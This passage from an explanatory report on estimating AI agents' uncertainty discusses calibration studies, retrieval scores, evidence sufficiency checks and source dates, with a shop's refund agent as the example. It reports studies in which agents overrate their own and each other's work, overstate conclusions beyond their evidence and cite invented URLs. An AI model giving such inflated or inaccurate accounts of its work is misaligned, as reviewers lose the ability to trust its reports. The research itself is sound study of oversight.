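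A confidence score at the end of an answer doesn't show a reviewer which part is doubtful, so Guo and colleagues trained a second model to write a marker mid-reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, though part of that gain may come from tidier output, because the original model often failed to give a final answer.

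The meaning of a confidence score also depends on when the model gives it. Before working on a question, a model can only estimate how often it solves questions like that one. Afterwards, it can estimate whether its particular answer is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) asked for both estimates in each response and trained them on different targets. The first was trained on the share of sampled attempts that succeeded, and the second on the result of the single attempt. On mathematics, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that used one estimate, and the model's accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best.

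All of these experiments trained open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. A company that rents a commercial model can't retrain it this way, so it has to use whatever confidence scores the provider's training produces.

### Predicting success on a whole task

An agent's estimate for a whole task has to cover its searches, its choice of actions and the responses of its tools, as well as its final text. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes an existing software project and hidden tests check whether the change works. The changes average 107 lines across four files.

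GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read the project's files and history, but it could not run code or tests. Kaddour and colleagues collected the estimates at several points:

- before the work, from the task description and the unmodified project;
- a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, from the record so far;
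- after the work, from the finished change, with a request to judge whether it was correct;
- after the work, with an instruction to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
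| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted success rates at least twice as high as their actual rates. The errors were mostly overestimates. On failed tasks, 62% of the estimates gave a chance of success of 70% or higher, while on solved tasks only 11% gave a chance below 30%.

Seeing the finished work did not help. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that it could not look up the browser engine's exact name for the setting. After reading a plausible-looking change, the agent estimated 82% and called the logic sound, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent solution makes the agent focus on how reasonable it looks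 rather than how hard the task was.

The AUROCs were higher before the work than after it for all three models, but the intervals are too wide to establish a difference. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Gemini had only 22 successes to compare with its failures. The overconfidence is far too large to be due to sampling error, but the ranking of the methods could change with another 100 tasks.

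The estimates made during the work fell as it went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%, which was lower than its real success rate. For both Claude and GPT, the estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a reviewer couldn't treat a falling score as a warning. Claude's AUROC at the last checkpoint was 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point and stayed there.

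Asking another model didn't solve the problem either. Before starting work, the three models made the same pass-or-fail forecast on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes above its own. Both models were overconfident about their own code and each other's.

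All three models now have successors. A newer agent that solves more tasks could have a smaller gap without being any better at judging itself.

### Looking for bugs first

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the average estimates and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

A lower average could mean that the model lowered its estimates about equally on every task, so Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop separately for solved and failed tasks. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction added no information about which changes were faulty. Claude's fell by 8 points on solved tasks and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. A larger drop on failed tasks would help identify faulty changes, but neither model's difference is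 statistically significant.

The bug report may be more useful to a reviewer than the score. One task was to change the book catalogue Open Library so that search results included an extra identifier. The standard check gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working. When told to find faults, the same model reported that a later function would drop the identifier before it reached the user, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change did fail, and a programmer who read the objection could have confirmed it by opening the function. A similar instruction might lead the refund agent to report the customer's second October order, although nobody has shown that the method works for customer service as well as code.

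### Rescaling corrects the numbers but not their order

If an agent is always too confident, a developer can correct its estimates afterwards. The developer collects past estimates and outcomes, fits a curve that links them, and replaces each new estimate with the value on the curve. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve. If drafts with a stated confidence of 90% have been right 40% of the time, the interface shows about 40% for a new draft rated 90%.

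Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the ordinary estimates that GPT made after the work, which lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model looked for bugs. The ECE would probably be higher on new work, because the success rate in a new batch of 100 tasks would vary by about five points by chance. Even a perfect correction would leave the AUROC at 0.58, because the scaling curve rises steadily and so keeps the tasks in the same order, as with Systems B and C in the first section.

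In an extreme case, rescaling can give nearly every prediction the same score, the average success rate. Lin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to predict its own success at every step of simulated household tasks. Runs that would fail tended to get higher scores than runs that would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.29. The researchers then rescaled the scores with a stepped curve that can never slope downwards. The best such curve for scores ranked this way is nearly flat, so almost every prediction became 11%, the average success rate across all the steps. The ECE fell from 0.65 to less than 0.001, and the AUROC rose to 0.50.

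### Why accurate step scores don't give an accurate task score

An agent could instead report its confidence at each step, and the developer could combine the numbers. Suppose the refund agent takes ten steps, gets each right 95% of the time, and reports 95% confidence in each. If the refund is right only when all ten steps are, multiplying gives the probability that it is right as 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently.

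If all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, perhaps because those customers' records are corrupted, the other 95% succeed. If no two failures fall in the same run, each of the ten steps fails in a different 5% of runs, so only half of the runs succeed. Perfectly calibrated step scores are therefore compatible with any overall success rate from 50% to 95%.

For two steps, the effect fits into one formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each step is right and ρ is the correlation between them:

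P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one step being right and the other being right. Multiplying probabilities gives the correct overall chance if each one is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were right, but a score for one step on its own doesn't measure this.

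Lin and colleagues tested how well multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicts the share of runs with no wrong step. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks with a built-in planner that calculates the shortest way to finish from any position. A step counted as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. After 20 steps, the predicted share was 49% and the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Errors clustered in the same runs, as expected when each action depends on the ones before it.

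Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can also err in the opposite direction and produce too high a figure, because small overstatements compound. In chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. The two errors partly cancel, to a degree that depends on the task.

Agents can also undo mistakes, and multiplying step scores doesn't account for this. In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B made its first wrong step about a third of the way through on average, and its stated confidence in that step averaged 86%. It got back to where it had been in 60% of these runs, but finished only 10% of them within the 50-step limit.

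### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues also compared agents' stated chance of success with a simple baseline, a curve fitted to predict success from the step number alone. The curve uses no information about what the agent is doing, so a useful self-assessment should predict success more accurately.

The comparison used four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B worked on the household tasks. The table covers the three open models and pools the predictions from all steps.

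| Task and model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | ECE, stated | ECE, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

In the household tasks, the step number predicted success much better than the agents' own forecasts did. Successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 is probably failing, but the agents' forecasts did not reflect this. Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast was 12 points below its actual success rate in the first ten steps and 42 points above it in the last ten. These errors would partly cancel out in a single average over the whole run.

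Results differed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered 72% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, usually within three steps, so the step number varied too little to rank the runs and had an AUROC of 0.50. Gemini's stated confidence ranked them better, but the model was overconfident at every step. Its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 was twice that of Qwen2.5-32B, an older and less accurate model.

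More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used multimodal models as they carried out tasks in simulated homes and offices, where some actions silently failed or undid earlier work. The models' forecasts of the final outcome improved as a run went on, but their judgements of current progress got worse. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, or failed to notice that a finished part of the task had been undone. Their confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish right judgements from wrong ones.

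Unlike a live monitor, a reviewer who sees only finished work knows how long the run took. In the HotpotQA test with Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of the 201 runs that ended after three steps were right, compared with 13% of the 15 that reached the six-step limit. Part of that gap exists because some of the longest runs never produced an answer, so they couldn't be right. The refund agent's reviewers see only completed drafts, so the shop would have to check whether long runs produce more bad drafts.

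### Past success on the same type of task

The shop can also make estimates without asking the agent. It can sort past drafts by type of request and count how many of each type were right.

A calculation from Kaddour and colleagues' figures shows that writing an agent's overall success rate beside every task would have been more accurate than any of the estimates the agent made before or after the work, including those made after looking for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, so giving 35% for every task would produce a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23, where lower is better. Its own estimates scored between 0.31 and 0.40. Using the overall success rate would score 0.17 for Gemini, whose estimates scored at least 0.51, and 0.20 for Claude, whose estimates scored at least 0.26. The comparison slightly favors the fixed rate because that rate comes from the same 100 tasks,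 and nobody would know it in advance.

Scoring each run by the past success rate for its type of task can rank runs, which a single fixed number can't do. In Lin and colleagues' household simulation, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 97% of runs on the easiest type of task and 14% on the hardest. If runs were split equally between these two types and scored this way, the AUROC would be about 0.92. Real work includes types between these extremes, so a shop should expect a lower AUROC. Even so, past success rates reflect differences in difficulty that stated confidence often understates, because Wang and colleagues found that a model's confidence falls far too little as problems get harder.

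The shop might find that its agent gets 97% of refunds right when the customer has one recent order, and 75% when there are several. Reviewers could then start with the second group, but every draft within that group would have the same score, as with System A in the first section. The shop also needs enough checked cases of each type, and it has none for a new type of request. The counts go out of date when the shop changes its policy or the provider changes the model.

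### Combining signals from the whole run

To rank drafts of the same type, a developer needs signals that differ from one run to the next. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three kinds of such signals on complete runs in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. They tested five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on simulated airline, telecom and retail customer service and on a separate tool-use benchmark.

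The first kind was token probabilities for the actions an agent took. The second was self-assessment, in which the model read the record of its own run and judged whether it had succeeded. The third was how well the runs agreed when each task was run three more times.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | one model call | 0.69 |
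| Agreement on the final message | three more runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement on which tools the agent used | three more runs | 0.71 |
| A second model's judgement that the runs reached the same outcome | three more runs, three model calls | 0.69 |

These averages overstate how well the signals perform, because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best version of each signal for each model and dataset after seeing the results. Token probabilities had the most versions and still ranked second to last. Self-assessment had only two, which makes its rank more impressive, and it takes far less computation than running the agent again.

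Results varied widely between settings. In one version of self-assessment, the model judged its own run, and the token probability of "True" was the score. In retail, the setting closest to the shop's, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.71 across the five models. In airline service, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, and for three of the models the score would have steered reviewers towards the good runs instead of the bad ones.

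Agreement about tools compares only the names of the tools and ignores the details passed to them, so it can miss differences that matter for refunds. If one run refunds the boots and another refunds the coat, they still agree perfectly, because both look up an order, search the policies and issue a payment. The second model's comparison of outcomes could catch the difference, provided the shop can repeat the run without paying the customer again.

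Other methods learn from many signals at once. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calculates 48 summary figures from the token probabilities at every step of a run. These describe how sure the model was at the start and end, how much its certainty varied within each step, how it changed between steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression, trained on past runs, then converts a weighted sum of these figures into a probability of success. The version below keeps only the most useful of the 48.

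| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, combined | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the first two benchmarks, the combination improved the ranking by about ten points. On the third, it mostly corrected the level, as rescaling does. It needs only a modest amount of data. With 100 to 400 past runs from SimpleQA, the simple regression had lower and steadier error than neural networks trained on the same runs.

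A formula learned on one kind of task may fail on another. Zhang and colleagues found that a formula trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.30 and its AUROC 0.63. They also trained a general formula on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that was not among the seven. Its ECE of 0.12 was slightly better than that of a formula trained on GAIA, but its AUROC was lower (0.65 compared with 0.69).

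The method also needs token probabilities for every step, which several leading providers no longer return. A shop that can get them would have to train the formula on its own refunds. Zhang and colleagues measured each AUROC within a single benchmark, so their gains are in ranking cases within that benchmark, which past success rates can't do. The shop could use its records to find the types of request that go wrong most often, and a combined score to choose between drafts within each type.

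## What do retrieval scores say about missing evidence?

Before the refund agent reads any policy pages, its search tool scores them. Many systems compare the highest score with a fixed threshold to decide whether the agent should answer, and a developer could show that score to a reviewer as "match: 85%". But the score measures only how closely a page resembles the query. A page can score high and still lack the fact the agent needs, and a high score for one page doesn't indicate whether the search missed another.

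### How a search ranks documents

When the shop sets up its search, software splits the policy documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns the text into a list of numbers called a vector. Training teaches the model to give similar vectors to questions and the passages that match them. When a query arrives, the model converts it in the same way, and the search compares the result with the stored vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity:

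similarity(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + q₃d₃ + …) / (length of q × length of d)

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The query is (3, 4, 0), the returns page is (4, 3, 0) and a page about parking at the shop is (0, 3, 4). Each vector has a length of 5, so the returns page scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the parking page scores 12/25, or 0.48. The search gives the agent the highest-scoring passages, often five. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

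If the shop deletes its returns page, the parking page becomes the best match, and its score is still 0.48. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) note that a semantic search returns its top passages even when the answer isn't in its index, unlike a web cache, which reports a miss when a page is absent.

Developers try to detect missing evidence by setting a minimum retrieval score. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) note in *The Magnitude Mirage* that widely used toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex support such thresholds. A threshold works only if successful searches tend to have higher top scores than failed ones.

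### Two meanings of "coverage"

Evidence coverage is the share of the necessary evidence that a system finds. Suppose a refund depends on three documents: the order record, the returns policy in force and the list of sale exclusions. If an agent finds only the first two, its coverage is 67%. Researchers can calculate coverage on a benchmark because annotators have marked the passages each question needs. In live use, usually nobody has marked the necessary evidence, so the system has to estimate whether something is missing.

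Many papers, including *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), use "coverage" to mean the share of cases a system answers instead of declining. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) also uses it to mean the share of claims that the passages support. "90% coverage" on a dashboard could therefore mean that the agent found most of the evidence, or that it answered most of the requests with whatever evidence it had.

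### Why the top score is a poor guide

Holdcroft and colleagues tested 11 retrievers (search models) on 28 public datasets. They counted a search as successful if the first 25 results included at least one relevant document, and measured how well the scores separated successful searches from failed ones. The table gives the range across the 11 retrievers. The gap is the first result's score minus the 25th result's score.

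| Type of question | Datasets | AUROC, top score | AUROC, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning (BEIR) | 4 | 0.58–0.75 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Conditions about time (TEMPO) | 12 | 0.47–0.65 | 0.53–0.71 |
| Logical reasoning (BRIGHT) | 12 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61–0.65 |

On BRIGHT, the top score was close to guessing for every retriever, including three that their developers had trained for reasoning. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards similarity in meaning. A document can be very similar to a question and still fail one of its conditions. If a customer asks about boots bought in a sale after 1 October, last year's returns page may score as high as the current one because it covers the same subject in nearly the same words, even though it fails the date condition.

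The gap uses information that the top score leaves out. Here are two invented searches, shortened to five results:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Search B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

A threshold of 0.80 on the top score does not distinguish the two searches. In Search A, one page stands out. In Search B, many pages are about equally similar to the query, which is typical of a search that found the right topic but no page that meets all the conditions. Other measures of the spread in scores did about as well as the gap.

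The gap between scores can mislead too. If the shop keeps five copies of the correct page, the top scores will be nearly equal even though the search succeeded. If the outdated returns page is the only one that mentions boots, it may score well above the others.

Holdcroft and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict right answers. Qwen3.6-27B answered 1,384 BRIGHT questions using the top five documents from each of 14 retrievers, and GPT-4o marked the answers. When the system answered every question, 63.5% of the answers were right. The table shows the accuracy when it answers only the questions with the highest scores or largest gaps.

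| Answered share | Accuracy, chosen by top score | Accuracy, chosen by gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

Answering only the questions with the highest top scores was barely more accurate than answering all of them. With one retriever, Qwen2, it was much less accurate. In the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, 39.1% of its answers were right, compared with 65.8% for all questions and 76.8% in the tenth chosen by gap. However, a tenth is only about 138 questions, and for two of the 14 retrievers, choosing that tenth by gap was less accurate than choosing it by top score.

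A reviewer cares more about the other end of the list, where the errors should be concentrated. The figures for the 50% row imply that the half with the smallest gaps contained about 57% of the wrong answers, while the half with the lowest top scores contained 51%. A random half would contain 50%. The average AUROC for right answers was 0.57 for the gap and 0.51 for the top score. The gap is the better signal, but it would save a reviewer little work on questions like these.

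A developer can also train a score on usefulness instead of similarity. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave a model one passage at a time and recorded whether it answered correctly and whether the passage supported its answer. They trained a small network to predict the result, and used the highest prediction among the retrieved passages as the confidence score. On short factual questions, this matched or beat methods that compare many sampled answers. Taking the highest prediction assumes that one good passage is enough, which isn't true when a refund decision depends on three documents.

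### Questions that need several documents

To answer "When was Parasite's director born?", an example from Chen and colleagues, a system needs one passage that names the director and another that gives his date of birth. Holdcroft and colleagues' test counts finding only the first as a success. In *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) counts a search as a success only if every needed passage is among the first five retrieved.

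Bacellar's main system searches once, uses the results to write further queries, searches again, and has a language model choose among the candidates. On 514 test questions from a benchmark called MuSiQue, it missed at least one needed passage 39.5% of the time. To predict these failures, Bacellar used nine measurements:

- from the first search, the top score, its lead over the second score, the average of the top three, the ratio of the top score to the average of the top 50, and how evenly the scores were spread;
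- from the second search, the top score, its lead over the next, and how evenly the scores were spread;
- the number of words in the question.

A logistic formula combines them into a probability:

P(found everything) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉)))

Each x is a measurement and each w is its weight. A sum of 0 inside the inner brackets gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 1 gives 73%. Bacellar fitted the weights on 486 other questions for which the right passages were known.

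When the system answered only the half of the questions with the highest probabilities, its rate of failed retrievals fell from 39.5% to 20.6%. The half it held back must have had a failure rate of about 58%, so a reviewer who checked that half would see about 74% of the failures. The probabilities were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035. These figures describe only retrieval, and Bacellar did not measure how many final answers were wrong.

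Results were weaker for simple dense retrieval, which runs one vector search and takes the first five passages. It failed on 62.1% of the MuSiQue questions. Bacellar's summary measure, which averages accuracy over every possible share of questions answered, fell from 0.790 for the main system to 0.556. Most of the drop reflects how often the simple search fails, although Bacellar attributes it to failures that are harder to predict. Randomly choosing which questions to answer would score 0.576 with the main system and 0.366 with the simple one, so the formula added 0.21 and 0.19 respectively.

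Some of the formula's success comes from question length, which has nothing to do with the documents. Length was its most useful measurement on MuSiQue, where longer questions tend to need more steps. On a second benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, length alone did as well as the complete formula. A long message to the shop might contain several requests, or it might come from a customer who likes to write, so the shop would need to fit the weights to its own cases. Thresholds that Bacellar picked to meet a target failure rate missed it on new questions in 56% to 67% of trials, so the shop would also need to set its threshold using a method with a statistical guarantee.

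### Do the passages contain an answer?

None of these scores measures whether the passages answer the question. Joren and colleagues proposed checking this directly. They define context as sufficient if the retrieved passages contain enough information to support a plausible answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. If the question is ambiguous, the passages must also make clear which meaning applies.

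The definition of sufficient context does not require the answer to be true, so that a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. The shop's old returns page is sufficient context for "What is the return window?", even though the answer it supports is wrong. If the search also finds the new page with the 30-day limit, and neither page shows which is in force, the context becomes insufficient because the pages contradict each other.

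Joren and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, make this judgement. They gave it the definition, one worked example, a question and the question's passages. The model's judgements matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues also found that an answer can be right even when the context is insufficient. Leading models of 2024 were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could succeed. In other cases the model filled a gap from memory or guessed the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. The check for sufficient context was also sometimes wrong. They therefore combined it with the model's stated confidence, which raised accuracy among answered questions by up to 10%.

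More recent tests show that models still answer questions without enough evidence and refuse others when they have enough. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with enough. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so stronger commercial models may do better. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that two newer Qwen models concluded that the information was unavailable when the first five results missed the relevant document. These models did worse overall than with no documents.

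Chen and colleagues' method, RINSE, tests for three ways in which evidence can fall short. The passages can leave out part of what the question asks, so RINSE checks whether every part appears somewhere in them. They can discuss the topic without offering an answer, so it checks for text that could serve as one. The facts can also be spread over several passages, with no single passage sufficient, so a small language model reads the top passages together. RINSE adds the three results after adjusting for the number of passages.

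RINSE was tested on pairs of similar passage sets, in which only one set contained an answer. The test measured how often that set scored higher, which would be 0.5 by chance. RINSE scored 0.837, and GPT-6 Luna, using Joren and colleagues' instructions, scored 0.784. The comparison favours RINSE somewhat, because Luna could only reply yes or no. Luna gave the same reply to both sets in 26% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half. On passages from ordinary searches, the difference nearly disappeared, with RINSE at 0.813 and Luna at 0.800. RINSE's advantage there is mainly speed, since it takes about 37 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

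Blocking answers with such a check also stops some answers that have sufficient evidence. When Chen and colleagues placed RINSE in front of the 12 models, the models answered 51% of the cases with insufficient evidence, down from 64%, but they also answered fewer of the cases with sufficient evidence, 78% instead of 86%. A shop could keep those answers by flagging the draft for a reviewer instead of blocking it.

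Buyers of such checks should ask how the developer built the test. Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the subject of the passage. The shop's problem is a returns page that omits the sale rules, so a test that pairs refund questions with pages about parking would be far too easy.

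### Checking each claim

Once the agent has written a draft, software can compare it with the passages. Qiu and colleagues split an answer into claims and pair each claim with each passage. A small language model then estimates how likely the passage is to support the claim, refute it or do neither.

Simple ways of combining these estimates can fail. Taking the highest support score can approve an answer that needs two facts when the passages contain only one. Averaging can hide a contradiction. If one of five passages has a 0.95 probability of refuting "the return window is 60 days" and the other four each have a probability of 0.05, the average is only 0.23. Qiu and colleagues instead train a classifier on several summaries of the estimates, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement. It labels the whole answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently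 supported.

On a benchmark made by removing passages or altering answers, this trained method had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure. On HaluBench, a collection of more natural errors, the trained method scored 0.33 at detecting bad answers and GPT-4o scored 0.74. A support checker that does well on artificial gaps may therefore miss most of the mistakes that real agents make.

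When an agent cites web pages, a check of its evidence can start with the citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. More searching lowered that share, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The other two measures stayed above 92%. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the claim is supported.

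Support rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, which may include sentences it was not meant to support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims were supported by a different cited page from the one attached to them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another test in which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims. It also reports that 3% to 13% of cited URLs were invented, and that a measure which assumes every source exists will overstate reliability.

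### Supported claims that are wrong or incomplete

A claim can match its source and still be false, as when the agent bases the refund draft on the old returns page. A source can also be true but apply to something else. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models true passages about the wrong year, place or person. In the shop, an example would be a returns page that correctly describes the rules for business customers.

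On questions that the models had answered correctly without help, a true passage about the wrong case made them switch to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. A false passage about the right subject did so 75.4% of the time. Adding the correct passage cut these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. True passages about the wrong case therefore mislead the models most often when the search has missed the correct passage. When asked directly, the models recognised only 62.4% of these passages as inapplicable, even though each one stated its scope. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

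A support checker would make the same mistake if the claim left out its conditions. "The return window is 60 days" matches the page for business customers, but "The return window for this customer's boots is 60 days" does not. The shop should therefore have the software add the customer, product and date to each claim before checking it.

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied another problem, overstatement, where a conclusion has some support but is stronger than the evidence as a whole. For each conclusion, one model searched all the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and contrary findings. A third model then rated how well the conclusion matched the evidence.

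On every dataset, at least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially overstated. The rates were about 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In the shop, "customers can return boots within 60 days" would overstate a policy that covers only unworn boots bought at full price. An ordinary support check could pass it because the page mentions boots and 60 days.

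Omissions are even harder to detect. The refund draft includes no claim that the boots were bought at full price, so a claim-by-claim check has nothing to compare with the sale exclusions.

### Evidence outside the search results

The methods described so far examine only documents that the search returned, so they cannot detect a rule in a document that the shop never indexed, such as a staff email about the autumn sale. They also cannot detect a page that a different query would have found, or determine the contents of a page that the agent failed to open.

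Repeating the work with different searches can reduce the second problem. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, altered an agent's run at a random point. They reworded a query, told the model to treat its earlier results as unhelpful and search again, or had it check its final answer. The confidence score was the share of altered runs that gave the original answer. Its average AUROC was 0.82, and the runs used for each score retrieved an average of 25 different documents, compared with 16 for other methods. If an altered run of the refund agent finds the sale exclusions, its answer will probably change and the score will fall. But if no run searches for sales, or the exclusions aren't in the index, the runs will still give the same answer.

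An interface can report facts about the search instead of another score. The software that runs the agent's tools can record them directly, without relying on the model's account of what it did. For the refund, a reviewer might see this:

| Fact about the search | Refund draft |
|---|---|
| Collections searched | Policy documents |
| Collections not searched | Staff notices |
| Queries | "boots return window", "refund policy" |
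| Pages returned, opened and cited | 5 returned, 1 opened, 1 cited |
| Pages that failed to open | "Autumn sale terms" (access denied) |
| Orders matching the request | 2 (boots, coat) |
| Required documents found | 2 of 3 (sale exclusions missing) |

Each line gives the reviewer something to do, such as opening the sale terms with a staff login or asking the customer which order they meant. A low count of opened pages does not necessarily mean that the agent's conclusions are overstated. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet its conclusions were among the least overstated in their test. Search results often include extracts, which may be enough to support a simple claim.

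The last line requires someone who knows the work to write a checklist of the documents each type of request needs. With that checklist, the shop can calculate the evidence coverage of every draft (67% here) and name the missing document. The checklist will miss any new rule until someone adds it.

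## Does the date of a source show whether it still applies?

The age of a page is a weak guide to whether it still applies. A reviewer who sees "last edited 6 December 2025" beside the returns page has a reason to doubt it, but still needs to know whether the 60-day limit covers this customer's order.

### Four dates for one page

Suppose the agent drafts the refund on 1 December 2026, and this time its search finds both versions of the returns policy. Each page has up to four dates:

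| Date | Old page (60 days) | New page (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6 December 2025 | 2 September 2026 |
| Retrieved | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Replaced on | 1 October 2026 | not replaced |

Software can record the first two automatically. The last two mark the validity period, when the page's content applies, and someone at the shop usually has to enter them. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) points out that database designers have long made a similar distinction between when a fact is true and when a system recorded it.

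The date the agent retrieved a page is the least useful, because a page opened a minute ago can contain a rule that ended in October. The date a page was written can also mislead. The new page was online for most of September before its rule took effect, so an agent that always trusted the newest page would have refused valid refunds that month. The shop may also apply the rule that was in force when the customer bought the item. The boots, ordered on 12 October, would then have a 30-day limit, while a scarf bought in September would still have 60 days.

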